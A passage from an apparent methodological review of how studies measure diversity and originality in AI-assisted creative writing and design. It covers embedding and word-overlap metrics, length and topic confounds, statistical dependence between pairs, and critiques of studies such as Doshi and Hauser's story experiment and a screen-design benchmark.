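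Two groups can have the same mean pairwise distance but different Vendi scores. If five people write "doorstop" and five write "soup", 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. If ten people in another group write ten different answers, and every pair has a distance of 0.56, the mean is the same. The Vendi score, however, is 2 for the first group and 6 for the second.

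*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of versions called orders, modelled on the Hill numbers that ecologists use to count species. Higher orders give more weight to common types. Boussioux and colleagues report an order-2 score of 12.0 for the 73 websites. They caution that the score doesn't give a literal number of designs, which is a better reading than their conclusion that the students produced roughly a dozen. The order-2 score is 1 divided by the mean squared similarity across all pairs, including each site paired with itself. The average similarity between two sites was 0.228. If every pair had exactly that similarity, so that no design recurred, the score would still be only about 15.

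### Which embedding measure works best?

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of diversity. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a set covers), balance (how evenly it covers them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built series of five sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences each, changing only one component within a series, and checked whether each measure put the five sets in the right order.

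No measure responded to only one component. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on real sentences. Graph entropy did best, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. It turns the embeddings into a network and measures the network's structure. Su and colleagues recommend against using mean pairwise distance.

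That advice may be too strong for experiments on AI-assisted writing, which usually compare a few hundred whole texts at most. Mean pairwise distance also did better when Su and colleagues used a different embedding model. Their results justify reporting a second measure alongside mean pairwise distance, but not dismissing every finding based on it.

The names of diversity measures are also inconsistent. "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. The sum grows with the number of works, so the two measures can rank groups of different sizes in opposite orders.

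### Measures of word overlap

Researchers can also measure diversity without embeddings, by checking how often texts repeat each other's words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares several such measures, including these two:

n-gram diversity = the sum, for n from 1 to 4, of (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

compression ratio = size of the combined texts / their size after compression

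Compression software saves space by storing repeated passages only once, so a high compression ratio means more repetition. Self-BLEU and ROUGE-L compare texts in pairs. Self-BLEU counts the short word sequences two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the other measures but only weakly with Self-BLEU, so the paper recommends reporting both.

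All these measures compare wording rather than ideas. A simple version divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Hold a door open" and "hold a book open" share three of five words, so their similarity is 0.6. "Hold a door open" and "stop a door from closing" describe the same use but share only two of seven words, so their similarity is 0.29.

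This difference affected the results of Jo and Raghavan, who ran two experiments with 11 measures chosen in advance. People wrote short stories in one and product pitches in the other, with or without a chatbot. For the stories, the difference in word overlap between people with and without AI had almost disappeared by the final version, but the AI-assisted stories were still more alike on most embedding measures. A researcher who had chosen only one measure could therefore have reported either result. Across both experiments, 19 of 28 embedding tests showed significantly greater similarity with AI.

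### What else changes the number?

Some measures of diversity depend on the size of the group. A larger group usually has more distinct ideas because more people contributed. A work's similarity to the average of the other works also rises with group size. If every pair of works has a similarity of 0.25, this measure gives 0.38 for a group of five and 0.49 for a group of 100. Mean pairwise similarity is 0.25 for both groups, provided that works aren't compared with themselves.

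People who write about the same subject produce similar texts even if they have different things to say. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) examines comments in two political forums on Reddit around 30 major news events. Comments in separate discussions became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. When the researchers removed the main shared topic from the embeddings, the increase in similarity disappeared. In an experiment with several writing prompts, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only works on the same prompt.

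Text length can affect measured similarity. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured their similarity with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts. Mean similarity rose from 0.904 for the first ten words to 0.968 for the first 150.

This matters because Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, by 0.0081, an eighth of that rise. To test how much of this result came from length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. Researchers can run this check on any study with the embeddings they already have, or compare only texts of similar length.

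Length affects word-overlap measures too. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, n-gram diversity was 2.64 for a set of full news articles and 3.04 for the first three sentences of the same articles. Randomly assigning people to use AI doesn't remove the problem, because AI may make their texts longer.

Some embedding models also ignore text beyond a maximum length. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) used a model that processes at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The typical human article had 523, so the researchers split each article into pieces and averaged their embeddings.

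**Style and spelling.** *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. It measured the mean distance between pairs of essays, using one embedding model for meaning and another for style. The AI essays were about as varied in meaning (0.824, against 0.825 for people) but much more uniform in style (0.089, against 0.348). Spelling matters most for measures of word overlap, which treat a misspelt word as a different word. If a chatbot corrected everyone's spelling, these measures would show less diversity even though the ideas were the same.

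Similarity scores depend on the embedding model. In the Reddit data, two random comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet, so a similarity of 0.5 is ordinary for BGE but high for mpnet.

Some researchers correct for high baseline similarity by subtracting the average embedding from every text's embedding and rescaling the results to length 1. Liu and Shu warn that this can create false effects. When they applied this correction to the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI-assisted stories went from more alike than the unassisted ones to less alike. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so the rescaling magnified the small differences that remained after the subtraction.

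Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies for the risk that text length had distorted the results. They found none at risk among the 14 that compared groups at one point in time and used commercial embeddings or models trained to compare sentences. Most of the risk was in studies that tracked changes over time.

### Why pairs are not independent

Fifty stories make 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each story appears in 49 of them. One very unusual story therefore lowers 49 similarities. A standard t-test on the pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is. If half of the variation between pairs arises because some stories are more typical than others, the true standard error is about five times the one the test would use.

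Scoring each story by its average similarity to the others helps but doesn't solve the problem, because each score still depends on the other stories. In the same example, the standard error would still be half its true size.

Jo and Raghavan handle this with a jackknife. They remove one participant, recalculate the group's mean similarity, put the participant back and repeat the process for everyone. The standard error depends on how much the mean changes:

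standard error = √[ ((n − 1) / n) × Σᵢ (Dᵢ − D̄)² ]

Here Dᵢ is the mean similarity without participant i, and D̄ is the average of all the Dᵢ.

Another option is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original works and can draw the same work more than once. Two copies of a work have a distance of 0, so the resampled sets are slightly less diverse than the original. With 20 works, mean pairwise distance falls by 5% on average. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out pairs of copies of the same work. If people contributed several works each, researchers should resample people rather than works, since one person's ideas may resemble one another.

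### Do the measures match human judgement?

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked online workers to write five responses with different content, then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. The wording varied in both sets, but only the first contained different ideas. Tevet and Berant then checked how often each measure, with the best possible cut-off, could be used to distinguish the two kinds of set. Guessing would be right half the time.

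| Task | People rating the whole set | Sentence embeddings | Distinct n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a story | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replying to a comment | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Completing a three-word prompt | 89% | 81% | 68% |

The embedding measure, mean pairwise cosine similarity, came close to human judgement on two of the three tasks and did much better than distinct n-grams on all three. But each set contained only five short responses, and the difference between five ideas and one is much larger than the differences that experiments on AI-assisted writing usually find.

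People also have limits as judges of diversity. In Tevet and Berant's pilot tests, raters found it difficult to rate sets of more than ten responses, so people couldn't reliably rate 150 stories at once. Rating the responses in pairs avoids this problem, but in another of their tests it was less accurate than rating the whole set and cost three times as much. Raters also gave low diversity marks to poor-quality sets, even when the responses differed.

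*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found signs of the same bias with longer texts. Three generation methods each produced sets of five stories, and three people rated each set. One method scored only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and its diversity rating was lower than its automatic scores suggested. Cosine distance matched the human ranking less closely than a measure the researchers designed for the purpose, but a ranking of three methods is weak evidence.

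*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used a language model in place of human raters, partly because of this bias and partly to save money. Its results show which measures agree with the model's ratings, and people might rate the texts differently. There is reasonable evidence that embeddings can detect different ideas in short texts, but much less evidence that they can do so in whole stories.

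### Predicting a loss of diversity before release

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and developers would need a new one for every model. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a test that needs no AI-assisted work. A developer gives a model the same task many times, collects unaided human answers to that task, and compares the mean pairwise similarity of the two sets. Azad and Baten call this similarity crowding and write it as κ, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculate

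ρ = (1 − κ of the model) / (1 − κ of people)

Δ = κ of the model − κ of people, or 0 if this is negative

A ρ of 1 or more means the model's answers are at least as diverse as people's. For embeddings, Azad and Baten define similarity as (1 + cosine) / 2.

Three models each gave 50 answers per prompt for short stories, uses for everyday objects and slogans for a smartphone. The human answers included 87 stories, 3,047 uses from 109 people and 659 slogans from 95 people. For slogans, κ was about 0.60 for people and 0.93 for GPT-5.4, so ρ, which is 1 − κ for the model divided by 1 − κ for people, was about 0.07 / 0.40 = 0.18. The table gives ρ for each model.

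| Task and type of similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, full text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stories, one-sentence plot summaries | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Uses for objects, embeddings | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Uses for objects, same underlying idea | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Slogans, embeddings | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Every value is below 1, including those for plots and underlying ideas, so the models repeated content as well as phrasing. The gap was smaller for plots than for full stories, which suggests some of the similarity came from the prose.

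The values of ρ for underlying ideas may overstate how close the model comes to human diversity. Suppose two people's answers share an idea 2% of the time and two of the model's answers do so 8% of the time. The model's answers overlap four times as often, but ρ is still 0.92 / 0.98 = 0.94.

Azad and Baten also estimate how much users lose when others rely on the same model:

cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

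Here γ is the value of standing out and X is the number of other users. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.331, so one other user removes 28% of that value and ten remove 96%. These percentages depend on treating Δ as the chance that another user's work makes yours redundant. That is plausible when Δ measures how often two answers share an idea, but embedding similarity isn't a probability. Plain cosine similarity would double Δ but leave ρ unchanged, so ρ is more dependable.

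The prompt also makes a large difference. When Azad and Baten told GPT-5.4 to answer as people with 32 different personality profiles, its ρ for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93. ρ rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Real users write their own prompts, so giving a model the same neutral prompt 50 times probably exaggerates how similar those users' results would be.

Editing also restores some diversity. Jo and Raghavan found that the first complete drafts people got from the chatbot were, on average, 43% more similar to one another by the embedding measures than the versions they submitted. A low ρ is therefore a reason for concern about a model's suggestions, but it doesn't estimate how much diversity the finished works will lose. Azad and Baten's study included no AI-assisted works, so it can't show whether models with a lower ρ make people's work more alike.

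## When do originality and diversity measure the same thing, and when do they come apart?

When a study reports both originality, which is scored for single answers, and diversity, which is scored for the whole set, the two results are sometimes the same finding. If researchers score each answer by its rarity within its own group and then average the scores, the average is a measure of the group's diversity. If they judge rarity against some other set of answers, originality can rise while diversity falls.

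### Average rarity is a diversity index

Suppose ten people working alone each suggest one use for a brick. Four suggest a doorstop, three a paperweight, two a wall, and one suggests grinding it into pigment. Under simple frequency scoring, an answer's originality is the share of the group that did not give it, so each doorstop scores 0.6 and the pigment scores 0.9. The average is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.70

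If pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i, then for any group

mean originality = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The second step works because the shares add up to 1. The result is the Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species in a habitat. It is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the group are different, if the first goes back in before the second draw. A study that reported this average as originality and the Gini–Simpson index as diversity would commit the jangle fallacy by giving one number two names.

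The same thing happens if researchers score rarity with the negative logarithm of the share, which gives extra credit to very rare answers. With logarithms to base 2, an answer from half the group scores 1, an answer from a quarter scores 2, and an answer from an eighth scores 3. The average is

mean originality = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

This is Shannon entropy, another standard index of diversity. For the ten people above it is 1.85.

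The overlap extends to measures based on distance. *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022) scores programs written in a visual coding language for beginners. It defines originality as a work's average distance from a sample of typical works, because frequency scoring can't separate two ideas that nobody has had before. If that sample is the set the work belongs to, averaging originality over all the works gives their mean pairwise distance, one of the usual measures of diversity. Frequency scoring is the special case in which the distance between two answers is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.

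The score also depends on whether each person's own answer is included in the group it is compared with. In the brick group, leaving it out raises the average from 0.70 to 0.78. This correction multiplies the score by n / (n − 1), where n is the group size, so it is large here only because the group is small.

Originality and diversity stop being interchangeable when researchers use the distance to the nearest work instead of the average distance. In the earlier case of five doorstops and five soups, everybody has an exact match in the group, so every nearest distance is 0, but the mean pairwise distance is 0.56. The equivalence also fails when researchers add up a person's scores, because the total depends on how many uses the person lists. Someone who lists ten uses worth 0.6 each gets 6 points, while someone who lists three worth 0.9 each gets 2.7. The equivalence doesn't apply to human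 ratings of originality either, because raters don't count how many people gave each answer.

### The same answers against three reference sets

Now suppose another ten people do the task with a chatbot. Seven suggest pigment and three suggest heating the brick to warm a bed. The group's diversity is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, well below the 0.70 of the people who worked alone. Its mean originality depends on the answers a researcher compares it with:

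| Reference set | Mean originality without AI | Mean originality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own answers | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| The unaided group's answers | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Both groups' answers merged | 0.815 | 0.675 |

In the second row, pigment scores 0.9 because only one unaided person suggested it, and the bed warmer scores 1 because no unaided person did. A researcher who scored everyone this way would report that AI made people more original. The third row uses the same answers but merges the groups. Eight of the 20 people suggested pigment, so it scores only 0.6, and a researcher who used this method would report that AI made people less original.

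The reversal in the merged pool is no accident. If qᵢ is the share of the AI group that gave answer i, then the average originality of either group, scored against the other, is

cross score = 1 − Σ pᵢ × qᵢ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93

This formula is symmetrical, so the unaided answers would also average 0.93 if the researcher scored them against the AI group. When two groups of equal size are merged, each group's score lies halfway between its own diversity and the cross score:

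without AI: (0.70 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.815

with AI: (0.42 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.675

Both groups have the same cross score, so it cancels out of the comparison. The originality gap of 0.14 is therefore exactly half the diversity gap of 0.28. When groups are the same size, comparing their mean originality scores against a merged pool is equivalent to comparing their diversity. The same is true of average embedding distances.

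The result can reverse again when the groups differ in size. If 30 people had worked alone and given the same answers in the same proportions, the merged pool would contain three unaided answers for each AI-assisted one. Mean originality would then be about 0.76 without AI and 0.80 with it. In this example, the AI group has the higher mean whenever unaided answers make up more than about 69% of the pool, so the number of people a researcher recruits for each condition can determine which group scores higher.

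Logarithmic scoring also has a problem when an answer is missing from an outside reference set. The unaided group never mentioned a bed warmer, so that answer's share is 0, and the negative logarithm of 0 is infinite. Researchers have to assign some small share to unseen answers, and the share they choose affects the average score.

The best reference set depends on the purpose. Someone who wants ideas that people rarely had before chatbots should compare against a sample of ideas produced without AI. A contest judge who reads entries made with and without AI will notice the eighth pigment suggestion, so the judge should compare each entry with the combined pool.

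*IDEAFix* (2026), which tests prompts meant to steer language models away from familiar ideas, measures both novelty and homogeneity with one metric by deliberately changing what ideas are compared with. To measure novelty, it calculates how far an idea lies from a body of common knowledge, so a low score means that the idea is familiar. To measure homogeneity, it replaces the common knowledge with all the ideas that the models produced for the same prompt, so a low score means that the models are giving similar answers.

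### The DAT measures diversity within one answer

The Divergent Association Task also uses mean pairwise distance, but applies it to the words in one person's answer. The score is 100 times the average cosine distance between all pairs of words, usually counting only the first seven valid nouns. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* describes a similar measure for tasks in which people give several words in response to a noun. It calls the distance between a person's responses "idea diversity" and the responses' distance from the noun "novelty".

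The Divergent Association Task (DAT) score is calculated only from the words one person lists, so it can't measure whether that list is unusual compared with other people's. The test's users still read the score as a measure of the person's creativity.

The evidence that DAT scores reflect human creativity is modest, and most of it is the DAT's agreement with another test that is itself only weakly linked to creative work. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reviews this evidence and finds that DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternate Uses Task. In two meta-analyses, scores on that task correlate with people's self-reported creative achievements at only 0.17 to 0.22, so they account for about 3% to 5% of the differences in achievement.

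*Beyond Divergent Creativity* shows that a method that isn't creative can get a high score. The researchers wrote a program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is furthest in meaning, on average, from those already on the list. It averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A language model might have learned a similar procedure or memorised a good list.

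### Do models with high DAT scores give varied answers?

The main experiment in the same paper tested whether DAT scores predict language models' results on other creative tasks. The researchers gave the DAT to 55 models from ten developers, 40 times at each of three temperatures, and compared the scores with the models' results on seven benchmarks. These covered creative writing, combining unrelated concepts, scientific ideas and the diversity of repeated answers.

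A correlation with a benchmark might arise only because more capable models do better on everything. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each model's benchmark result from its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and correlated the DAT with the part that the exam didn't predict. Two benchmarks measured the diversity of a model's responses:

| Benchmark | Correlation with DAT | With capability removed |
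|---|---|---|
| Hivemind: average distance between responses to the same question | 0.30 (25 models) | −0.01 (21 models) |
| NoveltyBench: variety and quality combined | 0.06 (27 models) | 0.08 (24 models) |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and some models with high DAT scores reuse many of the same words from list to list. GPT-5.4 had the highest average DAT score of the 55 models, 91.7, but used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1 and in all 40 at a temperature of 2. Cohere's Command R+ scored a little lower, at 87.7, but used 351 different words out of a possible 400, compared with 98 for GPT-5.4. Its most common word appeared in only seven lists.

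The paper calls the ability to connect distant ideas in a single response "point creativity" and the ability to give different responses each time "distributional creativity". It suggests that the two may be separate in language models. The repeated words are strong evidence that they can be. The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence, because so few models had results on both tests. With 21 models, a correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true value between about −0.45 and 0.44. GPT-5.4 had no result on either diversity benchmark.

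The change from 0.30 to −0.01 is also hard to interpret. The second calculation excluded four models that had no MMLU-Pro result. One of them, Command R+, had the highest Hivemind diversity of any model and a high DAT score, so its absence may explain part of the fall. The Hivemind figures were estimated from published ranges and could be off by 0.05 in either direction. The estimates for all 25 models lay between 0.11 and 0.23, so errors of that size would hide a moderate relationship. NoveltyBench scores also depend on quality as well as variety, so they don't measure diversity alone.

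Scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) correlated with scores on three creative writing benchmarks, at between 0.39 and 0.68 after controlling for model capability. A high DAT score is therefore some evidence that a model will write a good story, but there is no good evidence that a high-scoring model's stories will vary from one attempt to the next.

### Individual scores and similarity between models

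Repetition by one model would matter less if people who used different models got different ideas. Wenger and Kenett tested whether they would in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), later published in PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). They gave three tests to 102 people and 22 language models, but used only seven models, each from a different company, for the main comparison. The tests were the Alternate Uses Task, the DAT and Forward Flow, in which people start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each following from the last.

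They measured originality within each response, for example as the distance between a suggested use and the object in the prompt. They measured variability as the distance between different respondents' complete answers to the same prompt.

| Test | Individual originality: models / people | Variability between respondents: models / people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.711 / 0.696 | 0.459 / 0.738 |
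| Forward Flow | 0.603 / 0.637 | 0.534 / 0.835 |
| DAT | 0.801 / 0.753 | 0.665 / 0.819 |

The models did slightly better than people on two of the three originality scores, but their answers were much more alike on every test. In the DAT row, both columns use distances between embeddings. The words within a model's list were further apart than the words within a person's, while the lists from different models were closer together than the lists from different people. (The two columns come from different embedding models, so 0.801 and 0.665 can't be compared with each other.)

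Part of the gap in variability between models and people may come from the style and length of the answers rather than their ideas. Wenger and Kenett adjusted the prompt until the models' uses were about as long as people's, and the gap hardly changed. But when they kept only one-word uses, the gap halved, with variability of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Sentence structure can't explain the remaining gap, but that gap isn't an exact measure of the difference in ideas, because one-word uses are only some of the answers and may be less varied in other ways.

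Seven models are also a small sample, and the significance tests treat pairs of respondents as independent. These limitations probably don't change the conclusion, because the gaps are large and consistent across the three tests.

Using models from different companies made little difference to variability. In a further test with ten objects, the average variability was 0.445 among unrelated models and 0.441 among five versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, though the shape of the distribution suggested slightly more similarity within the Llama family. If an office switched from one shared chatbot to chatbots from different companies, the suggestions might still overlap a good deal.

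Changing the prompt can move originality and variability in the same direction or in opposite directions. When the models were told to give bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score, their originality on the Alternate Uses Task rose from 0.711 to 0.754 and their variability from 0.459 to 0.576. When they were told to give "generic and unoriginal" answers, originality fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.702, but variability rose from 0.459 to 0.492. With both prompts, variability stayed far below the human figure of 0.738.

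Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that Wenger and Kenett also tried raising the temperature. The responses became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that no longer answered the prompt. According to Dolan, the researchers caution that their results come from verbal tests and may not apply to drawing or music.

Among people, too, higher originality does not always come with greater variability. Wenger and Kenett compared their 102 participants with people who had taken the same tests in earlier studies. The earlier participants scored higher individually on all three tests, but their answers to Forward Flow and the DAT varied less from person to person.

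### Varied scores don't mean varied ideas

Some studies of "variability" measure how much a model's scores differ from one attempt to the next. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task (DAT) 100 times with each of two prompts, and also gave them the Alternate Uses Task. They asked, among other things, whether models produce diverse ideas or converge on the same ones.

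On the DAT, the models' average attempt scored higher than 60% of people, but individual attempts across all the models ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. Even GPT-4.5, one of the stronger models, fell below the human median in 6 of 100 attempts. Haase and colleagues warn that because scores vary substantially within a model, a researcher who tests it only once may badly misjudge it.

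That warning is sound, but the spread of scores doesn't answer the question about ideas. Suppose a model gives the same nine words in two lists and changes only the tenth. If the old word had an average distance of 0.9 from the other nine and the new one has an average of 0.7, the score falls by

100 × (9 × 0.2) / 45 = 4 points

because the changed word appears in nine of the 45 pairs. Human scores have a standard deviation of about 6.4, so a fall of 4 points could take a list from roughly the 73rd percentile to the 50th. The scores would look unstable although the lists were almost identical. Conversely, two lists with no words in common could both score 80. Haase and colleagues recorded the models' raw responses, so it would be possible to count the repeated words and answer their question directly.

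On the Alternate Uses Task, every model did better than the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the human top 10%. Haase and colleagues suggest that this shortage of outstanding ideas may help explain why pieces of AI-assisted work are so similar to one another. It can't be the whole explanation, because ideas can be ordinary without being alike. For example, a hundred people could each suggest a different ordinary use for a brick.

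*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) also analyses scores, this time for 12 models and ten prompts. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality scores, and the choice of prompt for 36%. Another 12% came from some prompts working better with some models, and 11% from differences between repeated attempts with the same model and prompt. The last figure suggests that a given model and prompt produce responses of fairly consistent originality. It isn't evidence that the model repeats its ideas, for the same reason that the large spread in the other study isn't evidence of diverse ones.

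### A benchmark that calls distance between models "originality"

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) applies a diversity formula to screen designs and calls the result originality. All the researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design. They had 15 recent models design screens for 80 tasks. Each task had two versions with the same goal but a different kind of product, such as a settings page for two unrelated businesses. Human designers worked from the same briefs. An automatic measure scored how similar two designs were in layout and colour, and subtracting that score from 1 gave the distance between them, from 0 to 1.

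Two of the benchmark's measures use this distance:

- **Originality** is the average distance between a model's designs and those of models from other companies for the same brief.
- **Creative range** is the average distance between a model's two designs for the two versions of a task.

A model's originality therefore depends on its competitors. If a model from another company imitated its style and joined the comparison, the first model's score would fall even though its own designs stayed the same. Averaged over all the models, originality is the mean pairwise distance between their designs, leaving out pairs from the same company, so the overall figure of 0.592 is the diversity of the models as a group.

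The human figure, 0.764, instead measures the average distance between human and AI designs. It is equivalent to the cross score in the brick example, where the AI group had a cross score of 0.93 but a diversity of only 0.42. Human designers could likewise all have produced the same screen for a given brief and still scored 0.764, as long as it looked different from the models' screens. The comparison supports the researchers' statement that the models' designs resemble one another more than they resemble human work. It doesn't show that people given the same brief produce more diverse designs than models do, and Rusia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare human designers on the same brief.

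Rusia and colleagues argue that a brief leaves room for many good designs by listing 51 possible layouts for one screen. They assign the layouts probabilities based on a language model's judgement of how conventional each choice is. The squared probabilities add up to 0.03, so two designers who chose at random from this distribution would pick different layouts 97% of the time. This is a Gini–Simpson index of 0.97 for a hypothetical population. Real designers might well favour a few familiar layouts, and Rusia and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are assumptions.

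Creative range includes a comparison between human designs. The average distance between designs for two versions of a task was 0.902 for people and 0.581 for models. Even when a model designed screens for two unrelated tasks, the average distance was 0.811. This is good evidence that the models responded less to a change of brief than the human group did. But several designers contributed to the human set, so the 0.902 doesn't show how much any one designer's work would vary.

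The models' rankings on the two measures showed almost no correlation (−0.13), although with only 15 models the uncertainty is large (95% interval −0.65 to 0.50). GPT-6 Astra ranked first for originality (0.646) and last for creative range (0.472). Its designs looked unlike its competitors' but much like one another. It might suit someone who wants a single distinctive website, but an agency that used it for every client would produce similar sites.

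High originality on this benchmark can also mean that a model failed to follow the brief. In a later test of 18 more models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810, above the human figure, but its designs met only 73.7% of the requirements, the lowest share of any model.

The benchmark's overall ranking gives originality a weight of 0.9 and creative range a weight of 0.1. Rusia and colleagues derive these weights from the chance that two AI-generated designs come from the same model, which is the sum of the models' squared market shares, or 1 minus the Gini–Simpson index. They estimate this chance at 0.10 from usage figures for OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The figures exclude tools that connect directly to a company's models. If usage were more concentrated, creative range should get more weight. At a weight of 0.25, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash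 overtake GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra's first place depends partly on how usage is divided among models.

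## What do experiments on AI-assisted work find under each measure?

An experiment can find that AI both raised creativity and lowered diversity, because the two results usually come from different measurements of the same works. The best-known example is an experiment with very short stories.

### One experiment, two headline findings

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five people wrote without AI, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Nobody could write their own prompt or paste an idea into the story. About 88% of the people with access requested at least one idea. The analysis includes those who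 didn't, so it measures the effect of offering ideas rather than of using them.

Another 600 people, ordinary readers rather than publishing experts, then read six stories each without knowing which writers had been offered AI. They rated how novel, original and rare each story was from 1 to 9, and the novelty index was the average of these three ratings. The usefulness index averaged their ratings of how appropriate the story was for its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it on. The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between each story and the average of all the other stories in its group.

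| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, rated by readers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty and usefulness, rated by the writers | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +10.7% of the observed range | +8.9% of the observed range |

Readers hardly distinguished between the three novelty questions. Cronbach's alpha for them was 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of questions. Readers could not have judged whether a story was rare among the participants' stories, since each reader saw only six of them, so they probably took "rare" to mean "unusual".

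The writers' ratings of their own stories are weaker evidence than the readers' ratings. Each story had one author but about twelve readers, so a real difference would be harder to detect in the writers' ratings. Writers may also have judged novelty by a different standard, such as whether the story was new to them.

The percentages in the table aren't comparable. The 8.1% for novelty is a rise of 0.31 points on an average of about 3.8. If the scale had run from 0 to 8 instead of 1 to 9, the same answers would have given a rise of 11%. For similarity, Doshi and Hauser got 10.7% by dividing the increase, 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100, by the 8.1-point gap between the highest and lowest scores among the unaided stories, rather than by the average.

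*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes similarity scores for AI-assisted stories as "rising by 10.7%", but its own table gives an average of 89.96 for the unaided stories, so the scores rose by less than 1%. That figure is also misleading, because short adventure stories all have similar embeddings. Judging by the standard error in the same table, the rise was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

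### Why the two findings don't conflict

The novelty and similarity findings differ in all three choices behind a measure: what is assessed, how it is assessed, and what it is compared with. Readers judge the novelty of a single story against whatever other stories they have in mind. Similarity is measured across a whole group of stories, using a formula that compares each story with the others in the group.

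Stories can be more novel individually and still be more similar to each other as a group. Suppose GPT-4 had given 40 writers the same idea, an island that turns out to be a sleeping animal. A reader who saw only one of these stories might find it more novel than a plain treasure hunt, but the similarity score would rise because all 40 stories shared the idea.

Another result suggests that writers stayed fairly close to what GPT-4 gave them. Stories by writers who could request one idea were about 4.3 points closer to an AI idea than unaided stories were. Each story was compared with the first idea its writer received or, if the writer had not requested one, with a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

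The loss appears as a fall in "collective diversity" in the paper's title, and as a risk of "losing collective novelty" in its abstract. Only "diversity" fits the measurement, which compared the AI-assisted stories with one another and not with earlier fiction. Like the chatbot users' answers in the brick example, the AI-assisted stories could have been more alike but further from familiar fiction.

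Before writing, all participants took the Divergent Association Task, which Doshi and Hauser treat as a measure of "inherent creativity". Access to five AI ideas raised the rated novelty of low scorers' stories by 10.7% (coincidentally the same as the similarity figure) but made little difference to high scorers' stories. The researchers describe this as equalising creativity scores across writers. This finding is separate from the loss of diversity, because stories can receive equal scores and still differ in content.

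### Story ideas from ten personas

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories had become more alike because GPT-4 answered the same prompt every time. When they ran one of the original prompts 30 times, the average similarity between two plots was 91.0. They then had a newer model, GPT-4o, write 30 plots as each of ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. The average similarity was 87.4 between plots from the same persona and 82.9 between plots from different ones.

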